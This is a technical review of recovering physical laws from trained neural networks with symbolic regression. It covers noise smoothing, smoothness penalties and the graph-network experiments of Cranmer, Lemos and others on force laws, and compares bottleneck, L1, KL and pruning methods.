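A better search would not have solved this, because the velocities across the duct depend on the last three coefficients only through one combination, g₂ − 0.5g₃ + 0.5g₄, and many sets of coefficients give the same value. Wu and colleagues also mention the network's training errors and regions of the flow where the coefficients hardly affect the velocity. On average, the network's values for these three coefficients were off by 32% to 69% of each coefficient's largest value, compared with 0.5% for the first. The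 formulas still reproduced the velocities with half the network's error, so accurate velocities did not show that the coefficients were right.

Wu and colleagues trained a network on velocities from a detailed simulation of flow over a row of hills. The formula distilled from the network had a velocity error of 4.6%, compared with 13.6% for a conventional turbulence model. It also worked on hills it had not been fitted to, and was more accurate than the networks on flatter hills but less accurate on steeper ones. On the steepest, its error was 8.49%, almost the same as the conventional model's 8.51%.

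### Smoothing noise

A network that doesn't overfit averages noisy measurements over neighbouring points, so its outputs should be a cleaner target for the formula search than the measurements. But a short formula fitted directly to the measurements also averages out noise, because it has too few constants to follow the random errors of a thousand points.

Kumar and Sumitra (2026), in *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, use a network only to smooth the data, and they use sparse regression instead of an evolutionary search. Sparse regression starts from a fixed list of candidate terms, such as sin x and x², and fits a weighted sum of them with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They compared their method with PySR and SINDy, an established sparse regression method that doesn't use a network. The test problems came from the Nguyen benchmark,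 a set of short formulas, the first four of which are polynomials in one variable, of degree 3 to 6. The table shows the error on test data and the average running time.

| Method | Nguyen-1 | Nguyen-2 | Nguyen-3 | Nguyen-4 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.2111 | 0.0802 | 0.0798 | 0.0039 | 24.6 s |
| SINDy | 0.0423 | 0.0425 | 0.0433 | 0.0463 | 1.2 s |
| Network, then sparse regression | 0.0087 | 0.0099 | 0.0122 | 0.0205 | 42.7 s |

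Kumar and Sumitra's method has the lowest error on three of the four problems. However, the published equation and code both fit the sparse regression to the original measurements, not to the network's outputs. The network therefore has no influence on the formula in the method as published, which is the same kind of sparse regression as SINDy. The difference in error may come from the penalty strength, which Kumar and Sumitra tuned for their own method.

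The formula the paper reports recovering for Nguyen-3 contains x⁴ and x⁵, but its published list of terms stops at x³ and allows only products of different variables, and Nguyen-3 has just one variable. The paper also gives no settings for PySR, which did worst on the shortest polynomial and best on the longest, the opposite of what one would expect. The results are therefore not good evidence that smoothing helps.

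### Errors the formula inherits

If one measures each error as a root mean square over the same points, then

error(formula, law) ≤ error(formula, network) + error(network, law)

Improving the search reduces only the first term on the right. The second depends on training. A direct fit doesn't have this second term, but it is affected by noise in the measurements. Refitting the constants on the original data, as Cranmer and colleagues did, can correct some of the network's errors but not a wrong algebraic form.

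The formula that copies the network most accurately is also not always the most useful. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distils a network that computes how fast a system is changing. The formula that best matched these rates had a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 23 simulated whole trajectories more accurately.

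Sometimes a formula's errors in copying the network offset the network's own errors. Alford and colleagues tested their network and formula on a grid of three-planet systems with equal masses and initially circular orbits. The network's predicted survival times were typically off by a factor of about 55, and the formula's by a factor of about 33. The network's predictions on this grid were blurry, and the formula was too simple to reproduce that blur.

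Matching the network can be difficult if its output is jagged, because a short formula cannot follow many sharp changes. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, measured how steeply networks and formulas respond to small changes in their inputs. On the California housing data, an ordinary network was on average 55 times as steep as a formula fitted directly to the data.

They tried two penalties to make the network smoother. The Jacobian penalty is the squared steepness of the network at the training points, while the Lipschitz penalty acts on the size of the weight matrices and so limits steepness everywhere. They ran 50 trials on each of 20 regression datasets. In each trial they trained an ordinary network and both kinds of smoothed network, choosing the penalty strength from eight values, and distilled each network into a formula with gplearn, a genetic programming library.

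Compared with distilling the ordinary network, the Jacobian penalty raised the formulas' R² on test data (the share of the variation that a formula explains) by 0.053 on average, and the Lipschitz penalty raised it by 0.036. Both penalties improved the average score on all 20 datasets, but the gains were uneven. With the Jacobian penalty, three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain was only about 0.03. R² rose from 0.11 to 0.33 on the FIFA dataset, but only from 0.9090 to 0.9105 on a power plant dataset.

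Even with the Jacobian penalty, most of the formulas were still poor, with an average R² below 0.4 on 12 of the 20 datasets. The search was small, with 1,000 formulas evolving for 10 generations and only the four arithmetic operators, so a longer search might have done better.

Smoothing makes the network easier for a formula to fit, but it also makes the network less accurate. On California housing, a moderate Jacobian penalty lowered the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.56.

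### When to fit the data directly

Direct regression is better when the data contain the quantity of interest, the formula is short and the useful variables are already known, because the network then has nothing to split up or infer. *Learning the S-matrix from data* (2026) applies symbolic regression to particle physics and similarly concludes that the method works best once researchers have identified physically meaningful variables.

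Training a network first can make the law harder to recover. In the SymTorch demo described earlier, the search recovered the law from exact values but not from the network's outputs, although the network had learned from noisy samples. Kumar and Sumitra's result on Nguyen-4 also favours direct regression, with PySR's error about a fifth of their method's, but their results on the other three problems don't.

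Few benchmarks compare distillation with direct symbolic regression on equal terms. Dhar and colleagues' 20-dataset test compares only formulas distilled from different networks. They report direct regression scores for two datasets, with an R² of 0.43 for California housing and 0.10 for concrete strength. On both, some smoothed networks had a higher R² and were less steep than the directly fitted formula, but this comparison doesn't include distilled formulas. In a separate test on California housing with PySR, they report that formulas distilled from smoothed networks were more accurate than directly fitted ones.

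Housing prices have no known short formula, so a test on them can only measure prediction. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search for equations, distinguishes predicting well from recovering the equation that generated the data. A smoothed network might improve prediction but make the equation harder to recover, since smoothing changes the function the search has to fit.

Even when the data are exact and contain the quantity of interest, a formula can be too long for direct regression to find in one piece. A network can then help to show where the formula splits into smaller ones. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark built this step into AI Feynman (2020), the program Wu and colleagues used to search for their formulas.

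## Recovering force laws from graph networks

Experimenters can track how each particle in a group moves, but that motion depends on all the other particles at once, so they don't directly measure the force between any two. A graph network splits the total effect on each particle into one contribution per pair, and each contribution may be simple enough for symbolic regression to find a formula for it.

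### Two functions and a sum

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. For a group of particles, each node is one particle, with a list of numbers v that gives its position, velocity, mass and charge. An edge runs from every particle to every other, so four particles have 12 directed edges and eight have 56. The network computes the acceleration of particle i in three steps, which resemble the steps of Newtonian mechanics:

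| Step | Graph network | Newtonian mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| For each pair | message eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ) | force Fᵢⱼ of particle j on particle i |
| For each particle | summed message ēᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ | net force Fᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ |
| Output | acceleration aᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, ēᵢ) | acceleration aᵢ = Fᵢ / mᵢ |

Here φᵉ is the edge function and φᵛ is the node function. In their 2020 experiments, Cranmer and colleagues used an MLP with two hidden layers of 300 units for each. The same edge function handles every pair of particles, so one formula for it covers the whole system, and the network can take any number of particles.

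Training only requires the network to predict the right accelerations, so its messages need not match the true forces. A message may contain 100 numbers, while a force has two or three components, and the node function may compute part of what physics attributes to the force. Cranmer and colleagues sketch a proof that if a message has only as many numbers as a force has dimensions, the messages of an accurate network must be linear transformations of the true forces.

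They also left out some physics they could have built in. The network received raw positions, so it had to learn that only separations matter. To help, they shifted all the particles by the same random amount during training, which changes the positions but not the separations. Nothing in the network makes the force of particle 1 on particle 2 equal and opposite to the force of 2 on 1.

### The particle simulations

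Cranmer and colleagues simulated six kinds of interaction. In the table, r is the distance between two particles, m is mass and q is charge.

| Simulation | Force between two particles |
|---|---|
| 1/r | attraction of strength m₁m₂/r |
| 1/r² | attraction of strength m₁m₂/r² |
| Charge | strength q₁q₂/r², with like charges repelling |
| Spring | proportional to r − 1, so it pulls or pushes the particles towards a distance of 1 |
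| Damped spring | the same, plus a drag proportional to speed |
| Discontinuous | attraction of strength r² beyond a distance of 2, and no force closer in |

They ran each one in two and three dimensions, with 4 or 8 particles. Each dataset had 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps. They drew masses and starting positions and velocities at random and gave each particle a charge of +1 or −1.

The network's input was the state of all the particles at one instant, and its target was the exact acceleration that the simulator had computed for each particle. Training minimised the mean absolute error between the predicted and simulated accelerations. Afterwards, the group recorded the edge function's inputs and the most significant number in its message for 5,000 examples from the training data, and ran Eureqa on these records.

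For the inverse-square force in three dimensions, this produced the formula from the start of the first section:

message = (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) · m₂ / r³

The force falls off as 1/r², although the denominator contains r³, because the numerator also grows with distance. If the other particle has mass 1 and sits at Δx = 3, Δy = 4 and Δz = 0, then r = 5 and the message is (0.063 − 0.308)/125, or −0.00196. At twice the distance in the same direction, the numerator doubles to −0.490 and the denominator grows eightfold to 1,000, so the message is −0.00049, a quarter of what it was.

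The constants 0.021 and −0.077 define a fixed direction in space, and the message number measures the pull along that direction. The network's other two message numbers measure the pull along other directions, so a complete force law needs three formulas.

Other laws can be read in the same way. In the two-dimensional 1/r simulation, the search returned (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx)/r². A separation divided by r² leaves a strength of 1/r. For the two-dimensional spring the result was

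message = 1.36 Δy + 0.60 Δx − (0.60 Δx + 1.37 Δy)/r − 0.0025

Apart from the small constant and the difference between 1.36 and 1.37, this equals (0.60 Δx + 1.36 Δy)(r − 1)/r. It is zero at r = 1, the spring's natural length in the simulation.

Cranmer and colleagues list no formula for the damped spring. The variables they gave the search did not include velocity, which any formula for drag needs.

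### Where the mass goes

The formula for the inverse-square force contains the mass of the other particle, m₂, but not the mass m₁ of the particle that feels the force. Tan and colleagues, who repeated four of the two-dimensional experiments with PySR, explain why. The edge function can compute either forces, which the node function then divides by m₁, or accelerations, which the node function only has to pass on. Both versions make the same predictions, so they fit the training data equally well. For gravity, the second is simpler because m₁ cancels out.

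It doesn't cancel for electric charges, where the force is q₁q₂/r² and the acceleration is q₁q₂/(m₁r²). One of the formulas that Tan and colleagues obtained for charges was

message = q₁q₂ (Δx − 0.033) / ((r + 0.036) r²) + 0.086

The formula contains no masses, so the message is a force and the node function must divide by mass. Tan and colleagues count the formula as the correct form, though it fits only loosely, and they note the extra constant and the missing Δy. The 0.036 added to r reduces the message by about 3% at a distance of 1, but by about a quarter at a distance of 0.1.

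### A failed recovery

For the three-dimensional 1/r force, Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network with 100 message numbers and no pressure to use fewer. The search on its most significant message number returned

message = (0.041 + m₂ · IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067)) / r

The IF function equals 0.021 when the other particle is above and 0.067 when it is below. The expected formula was a mixture of Δx, Δy and Δz divided by r². This formula includes the other particle's mass and a 1/r dependence, but almost no information about direction. Two particles on opposite sides at the same height would produce the same message, although they pull in opposite directions.

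This network predicted accelerations with a test error of 0.051, about the same as the 0.050 of a network limited to three message numbers. But the true force components explained none of the variation in its main message numbers, whereas they explained practically all of it in the smaller network. A low prediction error therefore does not show that the messages are forces. Cranmer and colleagues claim that a strong inductive bias makes recovery more likely, but they make no general claim about when it will succeed.

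### Summing energies instead of forces

Physicists can also describe motion through energy. The Hamiltonian, H, is the total energy of a system written as a function of every particle's position q and momentum p. Its derivatives give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Earlier Hamiltonian graph networks computed the total energy from high-dimensional descriptions of the particles, which are hard to interpret. Cranmer and colleagues simplified the design to a plain sum:

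H = Σᵢ H_self(vᵢ) + Σ H_pair(vᵢ, vⱼ)

One MLP computes the energy that each particle has by itself, such as its kinetic energy, and another computes the energy of each pair joined by an edge. The software differentiates the sum of these energies to get accelerations, and training compares them with the simulated ones. Each message is now a single number, so nobody has to choose the message dimension, and there are no force components to mix.

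For the charge simulation, the search on the pair energy returned

H_pair = 0.0019 q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143 q₁ − 0.00112 q₁q₂

Only the first term depends on distance, and it has the form of the electric potential, q₁q₂/r. Differentiating it gives the inverse-square force. The other terms disappear when differentiated, so they don't affect the motion. The formula has a factor of 0.0019 where the simulation used 1. Cranmer and colleagues had allowed for any constant there, so the formula gives the shape of the potential but not its strength.

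These extra terms make the network harder to check. An energy network can add any function of the masses and charges to its messages without changing the motion, so the researchers had to rely on the formula search to find out whether it had learned the right potential. With forces, they could compare the messages with the true components before searching for any formula.

The energy networks predicted about as well overall as the force networks, but results varied by system. In three dimensions, the energy networks' test error was 0.010 for springs, compared with 0.090 for the best force network, and 3.5 for charges, compared with 0.94.

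Both designs assume that interactions can be written as sums over pairs. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) uses another kind of energy-based network to study an interaction that no such sum can represent, the Axilrod–Teller energy of three atoms, which depends on the angles of the triangle they form. One of its tests replaces the simulator's exact accelerations with estimates from successive positions, as an experimenter would have to do, and these estimates were off by 0.7%. The researchers ran two searches in each of two conditions, and one search in each condition found the correct form. Those two searches gave 3.04 and 3.11 for the coefficient of the angular term, whose true value is 3.

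### Thirty years of the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the solar system without giving the network exact accelerations or known masses. From NASA's HORIZONS service, they took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets, and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kg) at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and validated on the last three. They calculated accelerations from the changes in velocity.

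NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory computes the HORIZONS orbits, which Lemos and colleagues describe as observations, by fitting a gravitational model to telescope, radar and spacecraft data. These orbits are very close to the real ones, but they are smoother than measurements would be, and they already depend on the law that the search was supposed to find.

The researchers built much more physics into this network than Cranmer and colleagues had in 2020. Instead of using a learned node function, the network divided each body's summed messages by a single number for that body, following Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). It computed one message for each of the 465 pairs, then applied it to one body and its negative to the other, following Newton's third law. Its inputs were the separations between bodies rather than their positions. It still had to learn how the force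 depends on the separation and the two masses.

Other choices dealt with the enormous range of distances and forces. The network received each separation as a direction and the logarithm of the distance, and produced the logarithm of the force. The training error was relative to the size of each acceleration, so slowly accelerating bodies counted as much as fast ones. The researchers also rotated the whole system at random in each training step, because the planets move in nearly the same plane and the outermost ones don't complete an orbit in 30 years.

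The masses were unknowns that training adjusted along with the network's weights. If every mass and every force doubled, the accelerations would stay the same, so Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's mass at 1 and measured the others relative to it. They trained the network from ten random starting points and restarted any run that got stuck in a poor solution.

The learned masses had a mean error of about 9.1%. The estimates were worst for bodies with little gravitational influence on the others, including Mercury, Venus and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so only its pull on other bodies reveals its mass. The network's mean squared relative error in acceleration was about 0.2% on the validation years, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5%. Its predicted orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months.

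The formula search used 500 data points that had played no part in training. Its variables were the two learned masses, the components of the separation and the distance, and its operators were the four arithmetic ones. PySR tested more than 100 million formulas. The one with the highest selection score was

F = −G · M₁M₂ · (Δx, Δy, Δz) / r³

This is Newton's law of gravitation, with a fitted G very close to the true value. Even with the network's imperfect mass estimates, the formula predicted the orbits better than the network did.

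Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses and G again. The mean mass error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits over the three validation years were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The correlation between mass error and gravitational influence strengthened from −0.64 to −0.87, so the remaining errors came mostly from bodies whose influence is so weak that the data hardly determine their masses.

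The result depends on the structure researchers build into the model. Lemos and colleagues write that recovery was possible only because of assumptions such as Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that spherical coordinates and logarithms made learning easier. Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which had none of this structure, did not yield Newton's law. The two studies also differ in their data and in how they obtained forces, so comparing them cannot show which assumptions matter most.

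### Later work on measured motion

Two more recent studies of orbits use symbolic regression without a graph network. In *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025) applied AI Feynman to tables of the Moon's position. The equation of the centre gives the difference between the Moon's actual angle along its elliptical orbit and the angle it would have at constant speed. AI Feynman found the equation's first-order form, but only after the researchers chose the coordinates and restricted the search. They regard this reliance on experts as a key limitation and propose a way to find the coordinates automatically.

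*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) recovers the law of gravitation in stages. From the masses, orbital radii and periods of bodies in the solar system, the search first found F = m(4π²/T²)R, the force that keeps a body of mass m on a circular orbit of radius R and period T. It also found Kepler's third law, T² ∝ R³. Combining the two gives a force proportional to m/R². Every planet orbits the same Sun, so these data cannot show how the force depends on the Sun's mass. The researchers therefore added data from binary stars and from planetary systems around other stars, including TRAPPIST-1. They chose the variables by hand. The planets' masses are also not independent evidence, since astronomers derive them from Newton's law.

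*Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024) applied the approach of Lemos and colleagues to a larger system, 960 simulated particles whose masses were hidden from the network. PySR recovered the dependence on mass and inverse-square distance, along with all 16 different masses. The network's predictions of individual paths still drifted because small errors accumulated. The review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) cites the solar-system work as an example of recovering a law from a network's messages, but adds that learned simulators on irregular meshes have yet to see serious use in astrophysics.

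The clearest results from direct measurements come from laboratory experiments. King, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring interaction potentials from stochastic particle trajectories*, filmed plastic spheres 1.3 micrometres wide as they drifted in water containing a dissolved polymer. The polymer pushes nearby spheres together, an effect called depletion. The team trained a graph network on 8,340 snapshots from 60 trajectories, and the network output the total energy of all the spheres in each one.

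Water molecules knock the spheres about, so even a perfect model could not predict their next positions exactly. King and colleagues therefore trained the network to make the observed movements as probable as possible. They supplied the equation of Brownian motion, with known values for temperature and friction. They assumed that the total energy is a sum over pairs of spheres, and ignored both errors in the measured positions and the currents through which moving spheres drag one another along.

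King and colleagues ran the trained network on just two spheres at a series of distances and plotted the energy as a curve, without searching for a formula. The curve's lowest point was at 1.33 micrometres, close to the 1.30 predicted by a standard model of depletion that treats the particles as hard spheres. The attraction had a range of 0.16 micrometres, longer than that model predicts. The researchers suggest that electric repulsion, which the model leaves out, explains both differences. The curve depends on extrapolation, because the network was trained on hundreds of spheres at a time and never on two.

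In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied forces that were not fully known beforehand. They levitated charged dust particles in a thin argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions, 200 times a second. Ions stream past each particle and leave a wake beneath it, so two particles can exert unequal forces on each other. A network with Newton's third law built in, like that of Lemos and colleagues, could not have represented such forces.

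Yu and colleagues did build in Newton's second law for horizontal motion, with three separate networks for three kinds of force:

- The interaction network takes in the horizontal distance between two particles, their heights and a stand-in for their sizes, and outputs the strength of a force along the horizontal line between them.
- The environment network takes in one particle's position and size, and outputs the force from the surrounding electric fields and ion flow.
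- The drag network outputs a damping coefficient for each particle, which the model multiplies by the particle's velocity.

A particle's average height stands in for its size, because heavier particles float lower. The interaction depends on the horizontal distance between particles but not on their horizontal position, and it may depend on height in any way. The researchers compared forces and motion averaged over short time windows, using a smooth weighting whose derivatives they knew exactly. This avoided differentiating the measured positions, which would have amplified measurement errors.

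The model explained more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations in several experiments. To interpret it, Yu and colleagues fitted the interaction network's output for each pair of particles with a standard formula for electric repulsion that the plasma weakens over a distance called the screening length. The fit gave the screening length and each particle's mass and charge. They also calculated the masses from the drag network, and the two sets of estimates agreed.

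The fitted constants didn't match common theory, which assumes that the screening length depends only on the plasma and that charge grows as the cube root of mass, an exponent of about 0.33. The screening length was almost three times as long for a pair of large particles as for a pair of small ones. The exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 in five experiments and rose with gas pressure. As a check, Yu and colleagues simulated particles that obeyed the cube-root rule, and the model extracted their masses and charges accurately. In the same test, wakes beneath the particles shortened the fitted screening length by 35%, so this constant doesn't describe the plasma alone. The researchers cannot yet explain the exponents.

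PNAS published the study in 2025 and gave it a Cozzarelli Prize the following year. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) calls it one of the relatively few cases in which AI has been used to discover new physical laws. The study discovered how the constants vary. A person chose the formula, which was already known, so the experiment did not test whether a search could have found the force law from the network's outputs.

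## Bottlenecks, sparsity penalties and pruning

A graph network trained to predict accelerations can make the same predictions with very different messages. In the failed attempt to recover the 1/r force, the network with 100 numbers per message predicted as accurately as the one with three, but its messages were not forces. A formula search can find the force law only if the messages contain it. Cranmer and colleagues sketched an argument in 2019 for when the messages must contain the force law, and tested it on more kinds of force in 2020.

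### Why narrow messages must be forces

Let g be the node function for one receiving particle whose own state is held fixed, so that g turns a summed message into a prediction. Let fₖ be the true force from neighbour k, and eₖ the message from that neighbour. The argument ignores mass at first, so force and acceleration are the same. It assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles.

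1. With several neighbours, the forces add up and the network predicts their total: f₁ + f₂ + … = g(e₁ + e₂ + …).
2. With a single neighbour, there is only one term on each side: fₖ = g(eₖ).
3. Replacing each force in line 1 with g(eₖ) gives g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … = g(e₁ + e₂ + …).
4. Adding messages and then applying g therefore gives the same result as applying g and then adding. A continuous function with this property is linear, and an MLP is continuous, so g multiplies the message by some matrix A: fₖ = A eₖ.
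5. If a message has as many numbers as a force has components, A is square. Forces point in every direction, so A has to reach every direction, and a square matrix that does so has an inverse: eₖ = A⁻¹ fₖ.

Each number in a message is then a fixed linear combination of the force components. The formula (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) · m₂ / r³ from the inverse-square simulation is one such combination, and 0.021 and −0.077 are entries in one row of A⁻¹.

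Line 5 fails for wide messages. If a message has 100 numbers and a force has three components, A has 100 columns but only three rows, so it maps at least 97 independent directions of the message to zero. The edge function can put anything in those directions without changing a prediction, so any single message number may be a force component, something irrelevant, or a mix of the two.

### The mass of the receiving particle

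The matrix A can be different for every receiving particle, because the argument held that particle's state fixed. With mass included, A turns a message into an acceleration, and training cannot determine how the edge function and the node function share the work. For gravity, each of these pairs makes exactly the same predictions:

| Strength of the message | What the node function does to the sum |
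|---|---|
| m₂/r² (an acceleration) | passes it on |
| m₁m₂/r² (a force) | divides it by m₁ |
| m₁²m₂/r² (neither) | divides it by m₁² |

The first two are the versions that Tan and colleagues used to explain the missing m₁. The argument allows many more versions than these three. The edge function could multiply its messages by any nonzero function of the receiving particle's mass, charge or speed, or rotate them by an angle that depends on that particle's position, as long as the node function reverses the change. The recovered formulas are simple because training happened to settle on simple messages, which the argument does not guarantee.

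The ambiguity also affects what counts as the "true force" in a test. In the 2019 paper, Cranmer and colleagues write the 1/r force as m₂/r, which is an acceleration because it omits the receiving particle's mass. Their 2020 comparisons probably follow the same convention, because a message without m₁ could not match m₁m₂/r almost perfectly when the masses vary widely.

### A fixed number of particles

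Line 2 applies the network to a pair of particles, but no network in these experiments was trained on two-particle systems. The 2019 simulations of free bodies had four or six particles, those of 2020 had four or eight, and Tan and colleagues used four.

If every training system has four particles, each particle receives exactly three messages. The edge function can then add a constant b to every message, and the node function can subtract 3b from the sum. This is why the formulas that Cranmer and colleagues expected to find all include an unknown constant. For the discontinuous force in two dimensions, the search returned

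message = IF(r > 2, 0.15 rΔy + 0.19 rΔx, 0) − 0.038

Two particles closer than 2 exert no force on each other, but the message between them is −0.038. The constant 0.08 in every formula on Tan and colleagues' inverse-square Pareto front has the same origin. In a four-particle system, each particle receives three messages, so the constants add up to an unwanted 0.24, which the node function can remove. A fifth particle would raise the total to 0.32, and a node function trained only on four-particle systems would probably still remove 0.24.

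A constant does little harm to a formula search, but a wide message allows something worse. Suppose that a particle always has two neighbours on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂, and that each message consists of the two numbers x and x². The node function receives the sums S = x₁ + x₂ and T = x₁² + x₂², from which it can work out both positions:

x = (S ± √(2T − S²)) / 2

For neighbours at 1 and 3, S is 4 and T is 10, and the formula returns 1 and 3. The node function can then compute both forces itself and add them, so the predictions are perfect even though the messages contain no forces. With a third neighbour at 2, S becomes 6 and T becomes 14, and the formula fails because it requires the square root of −8.

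Cranmer and colleagues call this kind of solution cheating, and in 2019 they tested for it. They trained networks with different message sizes on a three-dimensional inverse-square force with either four or six bodies, then ran them on other numbers of bodies. Error rose sharply with the number of bodies in networks that used more than three numbers per message, while networks that used two or three generalised better. Running a network on a larger system can therefore expose messages that are not forces, even when a test at the training size shows nothing wrong.

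Real networks also don't predict perfectly, so their messages can only be approximately linear in the forces. Experiments are needed to determine how close they come.

### Four training methods

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on the same simulations in four ways. In the *standard* network, each message has 100 numbers, with no penalty for using them all. In the *bottleneck* network, each message has as many numbers as the simulation has dimensions, two or three.

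The *L1* network has 100 message numbers, but its training adds a penalty for using them. Training minimises

prediction error + 0.01 × (average over pairs of Σ|eⱼ|) + 10⁻⁸ × Σw²

where eⱼ are the numbers in a message and w are the network's weights. A message number that averages 1 in size adds 0.01 to the total. If it does nothing for the predictions, training can lower the total by pushing it to zero. The network could also reduce the penalty by making every message tiny and having the node function magnify the sum. The last term discourages this, because magnifying takes large weights.

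The *KL* network replaces each message number with a bell curve. The edge function outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of the 100 numbers, and the network draws a random value from each curve every time it runs. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure from the SLIME comparison, between each curve and a standard bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1. Up to a constant, it comes to

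Σ ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ²)

This penalty is lowest when μ is 0 and σ² is 1 for every pair of particles, so an unused number becomes pure noise, whereas under the L1 penalty it becomes zero. A useful number needs a mean that varies with the particles, which increases the penalty.

The bottleneck requires the researcher to know the right number of dimensions. The two penalties are supposed to find it during training.

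### Which networks learned forces

To find out what the messages contained, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three most active message numbers from each network and fitted each one with a linear combination of the true force components. For the KL network, "most active" meant the highest KL divergence, and for the others the highest variance. The table gives the R² of these fits, where 1 means the messages are exact linear combinations of the force components. A tick means symbolic regression recovered the force law from the network.

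| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 ✗ | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 ✗ | 0.185 ✗ |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013 ✗ | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 ✗ | 0.425 ✗ |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 ✗ | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 ✗ |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 ✗ | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 ✗ |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
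| Spring, 3D | 0.036 ✗ | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The bottleneck networks learned forces in all eight simulations, as the argument implies, while the standard networks learned them in none. The L1 networks did as well as the bottleneck networks except in the charge simulations, where they failed completely.

The ambiguity about the receiving particle might explain the failure on charges. Each particle's charge is +1 or −1 at random. An edge function could leave out the receiving particle's charge q₁ and send messages of strength q₂/r², which the node function would then multiply by q₁. These messages would follow an exact law but have the wrong sign for half of the pairs, so a fit to the true force would have an R² near zero. R² alone cannot distinguish such messages from meaningless ones.

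The KL results are harder to interpret. The search recovered the three-dimensional 1/r law from messages with an R² of only 0.332, but it missed the two-dimensional inverse-square law, where R² was 0.770. The table's tick for the three-dimensional spring is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Cranmer and colleagues list a KL network's formula for the same simulation, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, as a failure because it doesn't depend on distance. They used PySR for the table and Eureqa for the formulas in the text, which may explain the difference.

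Prediction error gave almost no sign of which networks had learned forces. These are the test errors for the three-dimensional simulations:

| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 1/r | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| 1/r² | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Spring | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |

Test error was a poor guide to which of these networks had messages with a high R² or yielded the correct law. On springs, the standard and bottleneck networks had the same error to two digits, but their messages had R² values of 0.036 and 0.995, respectively. On charges, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four, but its messages had an R² of only 0.002. On the 1/r force, the KL network had about 70 times the error of the bottleneck network, but the symbolic search still recovered the law from it.

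Across all twelve simulations, including damped springs and the discontinuous force, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four in eight cases and tied for the lowest in another. Cranmer and colleagues had limited training time, and they speculate that a wide network is easier to train because it is more likely to contain a good smaller network from the start.

### The 2026 replication

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four forces in two dimensions and added a fifth method, *pruning*. The network starts with 100 message numbers. At intervals during training, the software runs 10,240 examples through the edge function, finds the message numbers that vary least, and fixes them at zero. The number of message numbers still in use falls smoothly and reaches its final value 65% of the way through training, which leaves the network time to adjust.

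They searched for a formula for each of two message numbers in every network, which makes eight formulas per method. The table counts the formulas they judged to have the correct form, and the forces for which they judged both formulas correct.

| Method | Correct formulas (of 8) | Both correct (of 4 forces) | Error, spring | Error, 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 24.07 |
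| Bottleneck | 8 | 4 | 0.16 | 25.25 |
| L1 | 6 | 2 | 0.20 | 21.67 |
| KL | 4 | 2 | 7.29 | 57.80 |
| Pruning | 8 | 4 | 0.23 | 23.77 |

Pruning matched the bottleneck on every force. Test error was again a poor guide, although the bottleneck did have a clear advantage on springs.

Standard networks did better here than in 2020, when they yielded no correct laws. The two studies used different networks and searches, so the cause is unclear. The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because the spring was the only force for which both formulas were correct. Both contained only Δy, so they can't be used to reconstruct the horizontal part of the force.

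"Correct form" was also a generous standard. Tan and colleagues list this formula from the L1 network among the successes for the inverse-square force:

message = m₂ (Δx + Δy + 0.435) / r³

The 0.435 adds a term that grows as 1/r³ when two particles approach each other, and no inverse-square force contains such a term. Because this term varies with distance, the node function cannot subtract it as it could a constant added to the whole message. At a distance of 0.435, the term is as large as the whole contribution of a particle lying along one axis.

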